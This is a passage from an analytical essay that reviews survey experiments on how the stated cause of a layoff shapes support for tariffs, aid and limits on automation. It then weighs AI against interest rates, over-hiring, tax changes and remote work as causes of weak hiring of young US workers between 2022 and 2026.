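Autor and colleagues favour another explanation, that voters rewarded Trump for confronting China whether or not jobs returned. They compare this with what happened after the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, when less-educated voters in regions that competed with Mexican factories turned away from the Democrats, apparently because they felt abandoned. Their evidence is that the trade war raised Trump's vote share by 1.07 points in zones that the China shock had hit hard, and by 0.46 points elsewhere.

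This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the hard-hit zones also received more than twice as much tariff protection (0.075 against 0.032 on the economists' scale). The gain in votes per unit of protection was almost the same in both groups. Places that had lost jobs to China seem to have given Trump more votes because they got more tariffs, and the figures do not show that they were more grateful for the same amount of protection. The poll better supports the idea that many people wanted confrontation for its own sake.

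In that case, voters who backed the tariffs were not necessarily fooled. They may have wanted someone to take their side, and they got that. A laid-off worker can reasonably value such support even if he never gets another factory job. But if people vote for that reason, elections are a poor test of whether a remedy works. A government that raises tariffs, sees no new jobs and gains votes has little reason to try something else, such as retraining or aid to the places that lost their factories. Joe Biden, who defeated Trump in 2020, left the tariffs largely unchanged, and Trump raised them again in 2025.

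If tariffs that addressed a real cause of job losses could fail without losing votes, a law aimed at something that had not caused the losses might do the same. It is uncertain how far this extends beyond trade, because the tariffs targeted a foreign rival, and voters may feel differently about a confrontation with a machine or the company that sells it.

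## Survey experiments that change only the stated cause of a job loss

Researchers can use a survey experiment to test what voters would have wanted if they had believed the jobs were lost for a different reason, which election results cannot show. Every respondent reads about the same layoff, but the employer's stated reason differs between groups. Researchers assign respondents to groups at random, so the groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the stated reason explains the difference.

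### One plant closing, six reasons

For *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2019), Rodrik and Di Tella paid Americans a dollar each to take a short survey in June and July 2018 on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for money. After dropping people who admitted to not paying attention and the fastest tenth of respondents, they had 5,685 responses, about 800 for each version of the story. The respondents were younger and better educated than Americans overall.

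Six groups read that a garment plant in a town called Creekstown was facing closure, which put 900 jobs at risk. A company spokesman gave the reason. An employee of eighteen years then said that many workers would become unemployed and the rest would have to take worse-paid jobs. The spokesman's reasons were:

- investment in automation and other new technology
- "lower consumer demand for the type of products we make here"
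- management failures at the plant
- a move of production to France to stay competitive
- the same move, but to Cambodia
- the move to Cambodia, with an added sentence about unsafe work and child labour in developing countries.

A seventh group, the control, read about changes at the plant but nothing about closure or job losses. Everyone then chose one of three government responses: do nothing, give financial help such as unemployment pay or training, or restrict garment imports, for example with tariffs.

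| Reason for the closure | Do nothing | Financial help | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure (control group) | 21% | 68% | 10% |
| New technology | 13% | 72% | 16% |
| Weak demand | 13% | 70% | 17% |
| Bad management | 14% | 74% | 12% |
| Move to France | 12% | 64% | 25% |
| Move to Cambodia | 8% | 61% | 31% |
| Move to Cambodia, with labour abuses | 10% | 61% | 30% |

Most of the figures for doing nothing and for financial help are calculated from Rodrik and Di Tella's "persuasion rates", which give each change as a share of the people who did not already hold the view. These calculated figures may be off by a percentage point.

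Financial help was the most popular answer in every group, but the news of a closure mostly increased support for tariffs. Among people told that production had moved to Cambodia, the share choosing tariffs tripled, and fewer chose financial help than in the control group. Naming Cambodia instead of France increased support for tariffs by about 6 percentage points.

Bad management was the only reason that clearly raised support for financial help, and it did not clearly raise support for tariffs. Rodrik and Di Tella suggest that people did not want to reward the managers, since a tariff helps the employer as well as the workers. This version does not isolate the effect of blaming managers, because the spokesman also mentioned investment in automation, in the same words as in the technology version. Still, people who read about both bad managers and new machines were less likely to choose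 tariffs than people who read only about new machines.

### Weak demand and machines led to the same answers

The most useful comparison for studying misattribution is between the weak-demand group and the technology group. The articles they read differed only in the spokesman's reason and in one sentence after it, which mentioned either "shifts in consumer tastes or spending habits" or technological progress. The two groups gave almost the same answers. Their support for tariffs differed by one point, and with about 800 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a gap of five points or more.

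Both groups were more likely than the control group to want tariffs, although neither closure was related to imports. The size of the difference depended on respondents' politics. The next table shows the share of each group that chose tariffs, by the candidate respondents had supported in the 2016 election.

| Respondents | No closure | New technology | Weak demand | Move to Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
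| Supported Clinton | 7% | 8% | 9% | 16% |
| Leaned towards Clinton | 9% | 16% | 14% | 24% |
| Leaned towards Trump | 12% | 22% | 24% | 42% |
| Supported Trump | 17% | 25% | 29% | 56% |

Giving weak demand as the cause hardly changed support for a tariff among Clinton's firm supporters but raised it by about 12 points among Trump's. Some of his supporters may have thought that a tariff would bring the plant more orders whatever had caused the job losses. Others may have assumed that Americans were buying less from the plant because they were buying cheaper foreign clothes, in which case they misattributed the job losses during the experiment. The survey had no question about what people thought had really happened, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

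The weak-demand article described customers losing interest in one kind of product, which a reader could picture happening in a booming economy. People might reach different conclusions about job losses caused by rising interest rates or a national slump. Respondents also could not choose the remedies that best fit the two causes, which were a tax cut or public spending for weak demand, and a limit or tax on machines for automation. Blaming machines instead of weak demand made almost no difference to support for tariffs or financial help, but the experiment did not test whether it makes people want to restrict machines.

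### Foreign workers and machines

Several other experiments compare machines with foreign competition. Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, ran two, one of them on a nationally representative sample. Participants read that either trade or automation had cost manufacturing jobs, and the stated cause affected their support for international trade, how negatively they felt about the losses, and their belief that tariffs could bring the jobs back. When Mutz attributed even one person's job loss to trade, white Americans became more inclined to think their country superior. Her results are good evidence that mistaking one of these causes for the other would matter, but she did not test weak demand.

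For *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc asked 3,505 Americans between December 2021 and January 2022 to imagine that a company in their area was laying off 1,000 employees. The stated reason was that the company was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology, or going bankrupt. The researchers used bankruptcy as the baseline because they regarded it as an ordinary result of the business cycle, but respondents were not told why the company was going bankrupt.

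Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how good different kinds of politician would be at preventing such layoffs. Three of the ratings made up a measure of support for radical leaders: a politician who thinks force is sometimes necessary, one who does not feel constrained by the rules, and one who does whatever it takes for local people even if it upsets others. The average score was 5.0 when the stated cause was bankruptcy. Offshoring raised it by 0.2, and technology by about 0.05, too little to distinguish from zero.

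Respondents were more likely to say that political leaders should prevent layoffs caused by technology than those caused by bankruptcy, and offshoring had about twice as large an effect. Voters who wrongly blame machines for an ordinary business failure may therefore expect more from the government without wanting a more radical leader.

Baccini and colleagues think offshoring has the larger effect because foreign workers, an out-group, gain from it. They expected white Americans in particular to see offshoring as a loss for people like themselves. To test this, they asked respondents to guess how many of the 1,000 laid-off workers were not white. Offshoring raised support for radical leaders more among respondents who guessed a low number.

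This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the researchers did not assign the guesses at random. People who guess that most victims are white may differ from others in many ways. White respondents' guesses were also lower than other respondents' by 50 workers for automation, almost as large a gap as the 56 for offshoring.

### Where the machines come from

If people react more strongly to foreigners than to machines, they might react more strongly to foreign machines than to American ones. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, tested this on 3,154 Americans in the autumn of 2020. Each read a realistic but invented article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. In two versions, machines replaced the workers. American firms had developed the machines in one, and firms in Europe and Asia had developed them in the other. In the remaining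 two, the jobs moved to another American state or abroad.

The experiment filled one of the gaps in Rodrik and Di Tella's list of answers by letting people support limits on automation. Respondents rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars, and regulations limiting a company's ability to replace workers with machines. Chaudoin and Mangini then calculated what share of each person's total agreement went to each policy. The averages for the October respondents were as follows.

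| Cause of the layoffs | Limits on automation | Tariffs | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-made machines | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Foreign-made machines | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Jobs moved to another state | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Jobs moved abroad | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |

When the machines were foreign, people put more weight on limiting automation and less on benefits. The differences are only two or three points, but they fit Chaudoin and Mangini's explanation, which assumes that many voters want their country to be self-sufficient and to export more than it imports. For these voters, a tariff both saves jobs and reduces dependence on foreigners. Limiting American-made machines saves jobs but hurts an industry in which the United States leads, so these voters prefer to compensate the workers. Limiting foreign machines saves jobs without hurting an American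 industry.

Chaudoin and Mangini conclude that the harsher treatment of trade than of technology may involve more than ignorance or misplaced blame, since it can persist even when people know exactly what caused a layoff. The same reasoning implies that Americans would be more eager to restrict automation, including American automation, if more of the technology came from China.

Even people who had just read that American machines took the jobs gave more weight to tariffs than to limits on machines. But many respondents may not have taken in the stated cause. At the end of the survey, 97% correctly named the industry, but only 63% picked the right cause from the four versions. Some of the others presumably remembered that machines were responsible but forgot where the machines came from. If many had forgotten the cause altogether, the effect of believing it would be larger than the differences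 in the table.

### Who gets the blame, and who deserves help

*Framing Layoffs*, by Brutger and Guisinger, measured both blame and policy support among about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada in the summer of 2020. All participants read about General Motors' real announcement that it would close several plants. The control group was given no reason for the closures, while each of the other groups read one of four explanations: changing consumer tastes, higher tariffs on steel and aluminium, competition from imports after tariffs had fallen, or the pandemic.

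Respondents then said whether they thought the factories were closing because of failed government policies, failed management at General Motors, or other reasons. In the control group, 32% chose government policies, 41% chose management and 27% chose other reasons.

Both explanations involving tariffs shifted blame to the government, by 27 points when higher tariffs had raised the company's costs and by 16 when lower tariffs had let in more imports. Support for reducing trade barriers changed only slightly, rising by about 5 points when people read that tariffs had hurt the company and falling by about 3 when they read that imports had.

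Of all the texts in these experiments, the pandemic version comes closest to describing a macroeconomic cause. It mentioned a "global recession and decreased consumer demand" that could mean millions fewer car sales. Blame for General Motors fell by 12 points, but blame for the government did not rise, and neither did support for tariffs, wage support or retraining. If people in general respond this way, a company can reduce the blame it receives by citing the economy, without shifting much of it to the government. But respondents were living through the pandemic, and they may have been more willing to excuse everyone for its effects than for the effects of high interest rates.

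The explanation based on consumer tastes, which also described weak demand, had no clear effect on blame for the company or on support for any policy. Backing for wage support and retraining did not change in any group, and Brutger and Guisinger suggest that views on such programmes are harder to shift than views on trade. Rodrik and Di Tella's respondents did become less likely to choose financial help when jobs went abroad, but they could pick only one answer, so each additional respondent who chose tariffs meant one fewer for another option. Brutger and Guisinger's respondents could support both tariffs and assistance.

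Neither study directly tested whether the cause of a job loss affects how deserving the workers seem. Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022), in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, give a reason to expect that it does. People are generally more willing to help workers they do not blame for losing their jobs, and a worker replaced by a machine has done nothing wrong.

Evidence from Spain goes against this expectation. For *Automation versus openness*, researchers showed respondents pairs of invented unemployed workers who differed in several ways, including why they lost their jobs, and asked which of the two should receive a basic income. Respondents did not see workers who lost their jobs to technology as more deserving than those who lost them to offshoring or bad management. In a second experiment, the scenario was a firm replacing its staff with either robots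 or foreign workers. Support for compensation was the same either way, but people were keener for the government to stop a firm from using foreign workers than from using robots.

People could also wrongly blame offshoring or bad management for a job loss, but in Spain neither mistake would have changed whom people wanted to help, probably because all these workers were equally blameless. A cause that reflected badly on the worker, such as laziness, might have made a difference.

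### When information changed little

Some researchers have tried, with less success, to correct people's beliefs about the main threat to jobs. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies by Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She gave people evidence that automation was a far greater risk to jobs than immigration or trade, but their views on immigration and trade did not change in any of the studies. Anil Menon and Zhang later gave respondents different forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, and this too had little effect on the policies they wanted.

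These results seem to contradict Rodrik and Di Tella, whose respondents changed their minds after reading a short article, but the two kinds of experiment differ in at least three ways.

Rodrik and Di Tella described one plant and asked what the government should do, so the cause was directly relevant to the question. Zhang gave people general information about the economy and asked for their views on broad subjects that most had probably already thought about. A person can accept that robots threaten more jobs than immigrants do and still oppose immigration for cultural reasons.

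The comparisons also differ. Rodrik and Di Tella's largest effects came from stories that blamed foreign competition, which gave people a reason to want tariffs, whereas Zhang was trying to remove such a reason. Someone who learns that machines are the greater threat may still see trade as harmful, and may think that jobs already threatened by machines need extra protection from imports.

In Wu's (2023) survey experiment, *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Americans who read about the threat from technology responded by supporting policies against foreigners that they believed would improve wages and job prospects. Wu argues that this is because they like technology and do not want to restrict it. The experiment is a more direct test than her earlier study, which correlated automation risk with attitudes to trade. Its result also means that correcting someone's belief about the cause of job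 losses could increase support for a policy that does not address that cause.

General information may matter less to people than information about their own jobs. Golin and Rauh told workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. The workers became more likely to say they would join a union, mainly because of those who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought, but no more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which workers watched videos of AI performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed their views on taxing automation and regulating AI, but not on ordinary redistribution.

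Another American experiment found no effect on average, but did find one among people who said they had already lost a job to robots or foreign competition. They were more likely than others to support nationalist policies after reading about a job loss with no stated cause, but not after reading about one whose cause was given. This is some of the most direct evidence that mistaken beliefs about causes drive part of the hostility to trade and immigration. But comparing many subgroups will produce some differences by chance, so the experiment needs repeating with more such workers.

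### Politicians' stories about AI

Most of these experiments concern factories and robots. AI also affects office work, and respondents might see it as a greater threat than robots. In work that Battiston and colleagues cite, Borwein and co-authors found that AI and automation raised support for candidates who promised to protect workers less than offshoring did. This matches the results for robots. Battiston and colleagues also cite studies of the United States and Canada, by Magistro and co-authors and by Borwein and co-authors, which found that people's political preferences correlate with how they expect AI to affect jobs.

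Battiston and colleagues ran a larger experiment of their own in October and November 2024, with 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States. Everyone except a control group read a statement by an invented politician. An optimistic version promised higher productivity, new jobs, and policies to promote automation and AI. A pessimistic version warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. No version explained a particular layoff, so the experiment tests how people respond to forecasts about AI, not to claims that AI caused a job loss.

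In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three online petitions on the subject. The table shows how much each statement changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
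| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want the government to act, but no more willing to sign anything themselves. Its readers were also more favourable to a tax on robots than readers of the optimistic statement. But all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution and regulation, which suggests that some people were responding to the subject rather than the argument.

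Battiston and colleagues also let respondents follow a link at the end of the survey to sign the petition they had chosen. About 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign, but around 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers argue that politicians have been slow to campaign on AI because talking about it moves voters towards the middle without mobilising them.

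That conclusion may be out of date because the respondents answered in late 2024. People who have since seen many companies attribute layoffs to AI might react differently to a politician who blames it.

The effects also faded quickly. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statement people had read no longer affected whether they wanted politicians to intervene or how much they supported any particular policy. The researchers note that much had happened in between, including Trump's election and the fall of the German government. Most other experiments in this section measured opinions only minutes after people had read the text, and Rodrik and Di Tella leave the longer-term effect as an open question. People who hear the same explanation for months from their employer, the news and politicians may hold on to it for longer. Brutger and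 Guisinger think stories about layoffs affect opinion through such repetition, since a single article had only small effects on attitudes to trade.

### How many people get the cause wrong

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which cause people read about. The results therefore show what people want if they believe a given cause, but not how many would believe it without being told. Estimating how much misattribution affects support for a policy requires both.

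Suppose a garment plant closes because of weak demand, and a tenth of the town's residents wrongly conclude that the jobs moved to Cambodia. If they respond like the participants in Rodrik and Di Tella's experiment, 31% of them will want tariffs instead of 17%. That 14-point difference among a tenth of residents raises support across the town by 1.4 points. If half the town makes the same mistake, support rises by 7 points. The experiment measures the 14-point difference, but not how many people would make the mistake.

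If the town wrongly blames machines, the same calculation gives almost no change in support for tariffs, however many people make the mistake, because the technology and weak-demand groups gave similar answers about tariffs. The effect on support for taxing AI or limiting its use could be much larger. None of these experiments measures that effect, because none attributes the same layoff to a recession for some people and to AI for others, then offers them both a restriction on AI and a measure to revive the economy.

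The calculation also assumes that people who misjudge the cause of a job loss on their own react like people who read that cause in a survey. They may not, since some people probably blame imports because they already want tariffs. In that case, the mistake would add less support for tariffs than the experiment suggests.

Brutger and Guisinger's control group read about the closures with no explanation, so its answers partly show what people believe without prompting. But the only choices were the government, the company and other reasons, so nobody could name machines, imports or weak demand. To learn how often people blame the wrong cause, researchers need to let people answer in their own words, as Gallup did with laid-off workers, and then compare the answers with independent evidence of why the jobs disappeared.

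## What caused the weak American job market of 2022 to 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, but *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year.

J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) puts the average gain over the previous year at 67,000 jobs a month. The country needs fewer new jobs than it used to. Goldman Sachs' *US GDP Growth Is Projected to Outperform Economist Forecasts in 2026* estimates that fewer than 70,000 a month would keep unemployment steady, and attributes much of the slower job growth of 2025 to a steep fall in immigration. One economist whom Rainey quotes called the November report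 "awesomely strong" because most people who wanted a job already had one.

The job market has been weak since 2022 because employers have hired few people. They have also dismissed few, which suits people who have a job and hurts those looking for a first one. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that rates of hiring and of leaving jobs fell in every age group. These rates fell both in occupations with high AI exposure, where AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks, and in occupations with little exposure. AI can hardly be the main reason employers hired fewer roofers and cleaners, so at least part of the slowdown must have a broader cause.

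### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised its key interest rate by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and make investors less willing to fund companies that expect profits only years later. Firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss people. Workers also stop changing jobs, so fewer positions open up for newcomers.

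*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) argues that rising interest rates explain most of what people have blamed on AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which sells AI and so benefits if they are right, but they rely on a large set of job advertisements that other researchers also use. Vacancies in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as rates began to rise, and dropped sharply over the rest of the year. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT, which made generative AI widely known, until November.

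Occupations exposed to AI may also be unusually sensitive to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. If rising rates hurt those industries most, employment in exposed jobs would have fallen even without AI.

Sweden's central bank also began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Economists writing in ProMarket attribute the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements to monetary policy, but conclude that AI is changing who gets hired.

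### Over-hiring, taxes and tariffs

Many companies hired heavily during the pandemic and later had more staff than they needed. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, but that gain had disappeared by November 2022. Part of the gain probably came from restaurants and shops laying off young staff while offices kept theirs, rather than from over-hiring. The end of the boom can explain why exposed occupations lost ground before ChatGPT, but not why they kept losing ground for more than three years after the gain had disappeared.

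A tax change also made software developers more expensive. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct all their research spending, including developers' pay, in the year they spent it. A company that took in $1 million and spent it all on American developers made no profit, but it could deduct only a tenth of that spending in the first year. It owed tax on the other $900,000, which came to $189,000 at the 21% corporate rate. It could deduct the rest over the next five years, but a young company short of cash might not have been able to wait.

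The loss of the immediate tax deduction for domestic research probably held back hiring at some software firms. It cannot explain much of the wider pattern, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results after removing technology companies and, separately, all computer occupations. Congress restored the deduction in July 2025, and young workers in jobs exposed to AI continued to fall behind over the following year.

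The tariffs and federal job cuts of 2025 could not have started the slowdown, which began in 2022, but they may have prolonged it. In an interview for *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026), Martha Gimbel, director of the Yale Budget Lab, which tracks AI's effect on jobs, blamed the low rate of hiring on political upheaval, the end of the pandemic hiring surge and the interest-rate rises. She also listed tariffs and lower immigration among the pressures on companies, but she did not estimate the effect of any of these causes.

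A fall in public employment accounted for the net loss of 6,000 jobs in November. Governments, including states and cities, shed 12,000 jobs, while private employers added 6,000. Prices had risen by 3.7% in a year and hourly wages by only 3%, so an hour's pay bought less than it had a year earlier. Inflation has also led the Federal Reserve to start raising rates again. Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reported that markets and economists widely expected the Fed to raise rates on 9 December, for the second time since September.

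### Young workers in exposed jobs

The main evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89% of its 2022 level instead of 110%). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

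The gap came from reduced hiring. Young people left AI-exposed jobs less often than before, and the rate at which they left fell at least as much as in other jobs. A wave of dismissals would have raised that rate.

The economists also drew on usage records from Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to separate occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Young people's employment fell in the first group. In the second group, young people's employment did not fall consistently, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. Interest rates do not obviously explain this pattern.

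Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that if AI were replacing young workers, their wages should suffer too, yet the Stanford economists found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. However, employers rarely cut starting salaries and may instead have hired fewer people at the same pay. The payroll figures also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

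### When did the decline begin?

A gap between AI-exposed jobs and other jobs does not show that AI caused the gap. The dispute about interest rates depends mostly on when the gap opened and whether it remains when researchers compare more similar workers.

By June 2023, almost half of the employment decline that an earlier version of the Stanford paper found among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. Iscenko and Curto Millet think that was too early for AI to have caused it. Companies could not build ChatGPT into their own software until March 2023, and OpenAI did not release a version with security guarantees for businesses until that August. The systems of the time also made frequent mistakes.

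They explain the early decline with arithmetic. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and for a year employers hire and dismiss nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26, and no 22-year-olds replace them. The group aged 22 to 25 falls from 400 to 300, while the group aged 26 to 30 stays at 500. A general hiring freeze can therefore look as if employers are singling out young workers, even if they treat all applicants alike. If hiring fell most in the occupations exposed to AI, it would produce the same pattern as AI.

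Interest rates explain 2022 and 2023 well but later years less well. The people missing from the 2022 intake would have been 26 by 2026, so the gap would have started to close if hiring had recovered in 2023. It kept widening, though interest rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell. Something must have continued to hold down the hiring of young people into exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by comparing occupations whose employment is estimated to respond similarly to rate changes. With this control, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 17.8 points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 17.9 points without it.

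The test is weaker than that tiny change suggests. The estimates come from interest rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make or build things, such as construction, so they may miss how higher rates hurt software companies and banks in 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same underlying research to support their argument, because it found that rate rises hurt workers with easily automated tasks. But that research dates from 2020, when "easily automated" presumably meant routine work more than the writing and programming that current AI can do.

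Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, made a second estimate from government records that match workers to employers, comparing industries within each state. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI and was stable in less exposed industries. Tucker found that exposed industries were not especially sensitive to unexpected interest rate changes, and that such changes could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline in employment. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because firms now employed fewer young people. If a firm that used to hire 20 people a year for a staff of 100 now hires 16 for a staff of 80, its hiring rate is still 20%.

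The effect of rising interest rates could still be mistaken for an effect of AI if young workers in exposed jobs tend to work at the companies that rates hurt most. To avoid this, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared workers within the same firm in the same month in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to their critics. If a firm cuts all hiring by a fifth, only an extra fall among its exposed young workers counts. On this measure, the decline became significant only in 2024 and reached about 16% by October 2025. They concluded that causes other than AI were at least partly responsible for the earlier fall.

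The estimates within firms are less stable than the simple comparison. In the August 2026 paper they still point to a decline, but their precision depends on which firms the economists include, and they changed more than the other results when the economists improved their data. The method can also miss real effects of AI. If a call-centre company replaces half its staff with AI, the company shrinks, and the method attributes the job losses to the firm's own problems instead of to AI.

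Controlling for education narrows the gap the most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap fell from 17.9 points to 9.1. In a second sample it fell from 19.3 to 5.9, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The pandemic may have damaged young people's education, or demand for graduates may have fallen for some other reason, and AI got the blame. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% college graduates, so there are few comparable jobs.

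The timing suggests that interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably caused most of the weakness in 2022 and 2023. AI has been a more plausible cause since 2024, because companies had usable tools by then and the systems were improving fast. On one set of programming problems, the share that AI could solve rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

### Why other studies find less

Several studies have found that AI had little or no effect on jobs. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reported that the Yale Budget Lab had found no discernible disruption to the labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A 2025 Danish study cited by Iscenko and Curto Millet found that workplaces adopting AI created and cut jobs at the same rate as before. Both findings are now mainly of historical interest because they describe companies using much weaker systems than those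 of 2026.

The Lab's newer analysis, from 14 October 2026, reached a similar result. It found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that AI's arrival had changed the mix of occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But this effect is hard to detect in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them had exposed jobs in 2022. If employment among those exposed young workers fell by a fifth, total employment would fall by only about 1%.

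Summer graduates are a better test, since they have to find a first job. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026 to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had not been to college. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to these groups. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking as unemployed raised recent graduates' rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

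This does not necessarily contradict the payroll data. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed in the household survey but does not appear in the exposed occupations in the payroll records. The survey also contains few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate rise.

In California, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May 2026. Claims rose and stayed high among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, in the San Francisco Bay Area, and in technology, but high interest rates and over-hiring would have hurt the same workers. In September the three-month average of claims from highly exposed workers was falling, by 4.4% or 9.1% depending on how exposure is measured. New graduates generally cannot claim unemployment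 benefits because they have no recent earnings, so the tracker misses the people who seem to have lost most.

A study of software vacancies comes closer to separating the effect of AI from that of a slowdown. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Modestino and Cheng (2026) found that advertisements for junior developers fell by 14 to 15% relative to those for senior developers after ChatGPT's release, with no such fall in mechanical engineering. Comparing juniors with seniors cancels out anything that hurt both groups equally. If slowdowns hit juniors harder, junior advertisements should also have fallen relative to senior ones in mechanical engineering, unless rising interest rates affected that field much less.

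Iscenko and Curto Millet also used Lightcast job advertisements and found that junior and senior vacancies fell in parallel. They pooled all occupations highly exposed to AI, which could hide a stronger effect in software. Employers may also have changed what counts as a junior job, since Modestino and Cheng found them asking for more experience under the same job titles.

| Researchers | Groups they compared | Result | Can it tell AI from interest rates? |
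|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall by June 2026 | Partly, but the rate measure is a poor fit for office work |
| Tucker | Workers aged 22–24 in more and less exposed industries | 12% fall by mid-2025 | Partly, with up to a quarter due to rates |
| Modestino and Cheng | Junior and senior software vacancies | 14–15% relative fall for juniors | Partly, if rates hit both levels alike |
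| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates, older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant relative rise in unemployment | No |
| Hyman and colleagues | Benefit claims from more and less exposed occupations | No statewide surge, but rises in some groups | No |
| Yale Budget Lab | Employment and measures of AI use | No clear link | No |

Remote work is another rival explanation, because new staff are harder to train from a distance. A report by the software company IntuitionLabs quotes a June 2026 finding by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Fairlie and Wu found some link between remote work and graduates' unemployment in 2026. In the payroll data, however, controlling for remote work reduced the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. AI can often help with jobs that people can do at home, so the effects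 of AI and remote work are difficult to separate.

The ADP payroll sample may also exaggerate the national effect. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared 2022 with 2024 in a large Census Bureau survey, they found a gap of 2.2 points between the most and least exposed jobs, against 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources gave very similar results for information, finance and professional services, but not for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did relatively well in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. ADP's customers also tend to be larger firms, and some young people may have found work at smaller ones.

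AI can create jobs as well. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt* found that employment was falling where AI could replace workers and rising where it helped them, with a modest net loss. Spending on AI also supports jobs in other industries, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

### How large was AI's share?

A reasonable estimate is that AI caused between a quarter and three quarters of the shortfall for young workers in exposed jobs. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison in the payroll data, which controls for interest rates, education and remote work together. Those controls leave 8.0 points of a 17.9-point gap in one sample and 5.1 points of a 19.3-point gap in the other. The upper figure comes from Tucker, who estimates that interest rates explain up to a quarter, leaving three quarters for AI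 and everything else.

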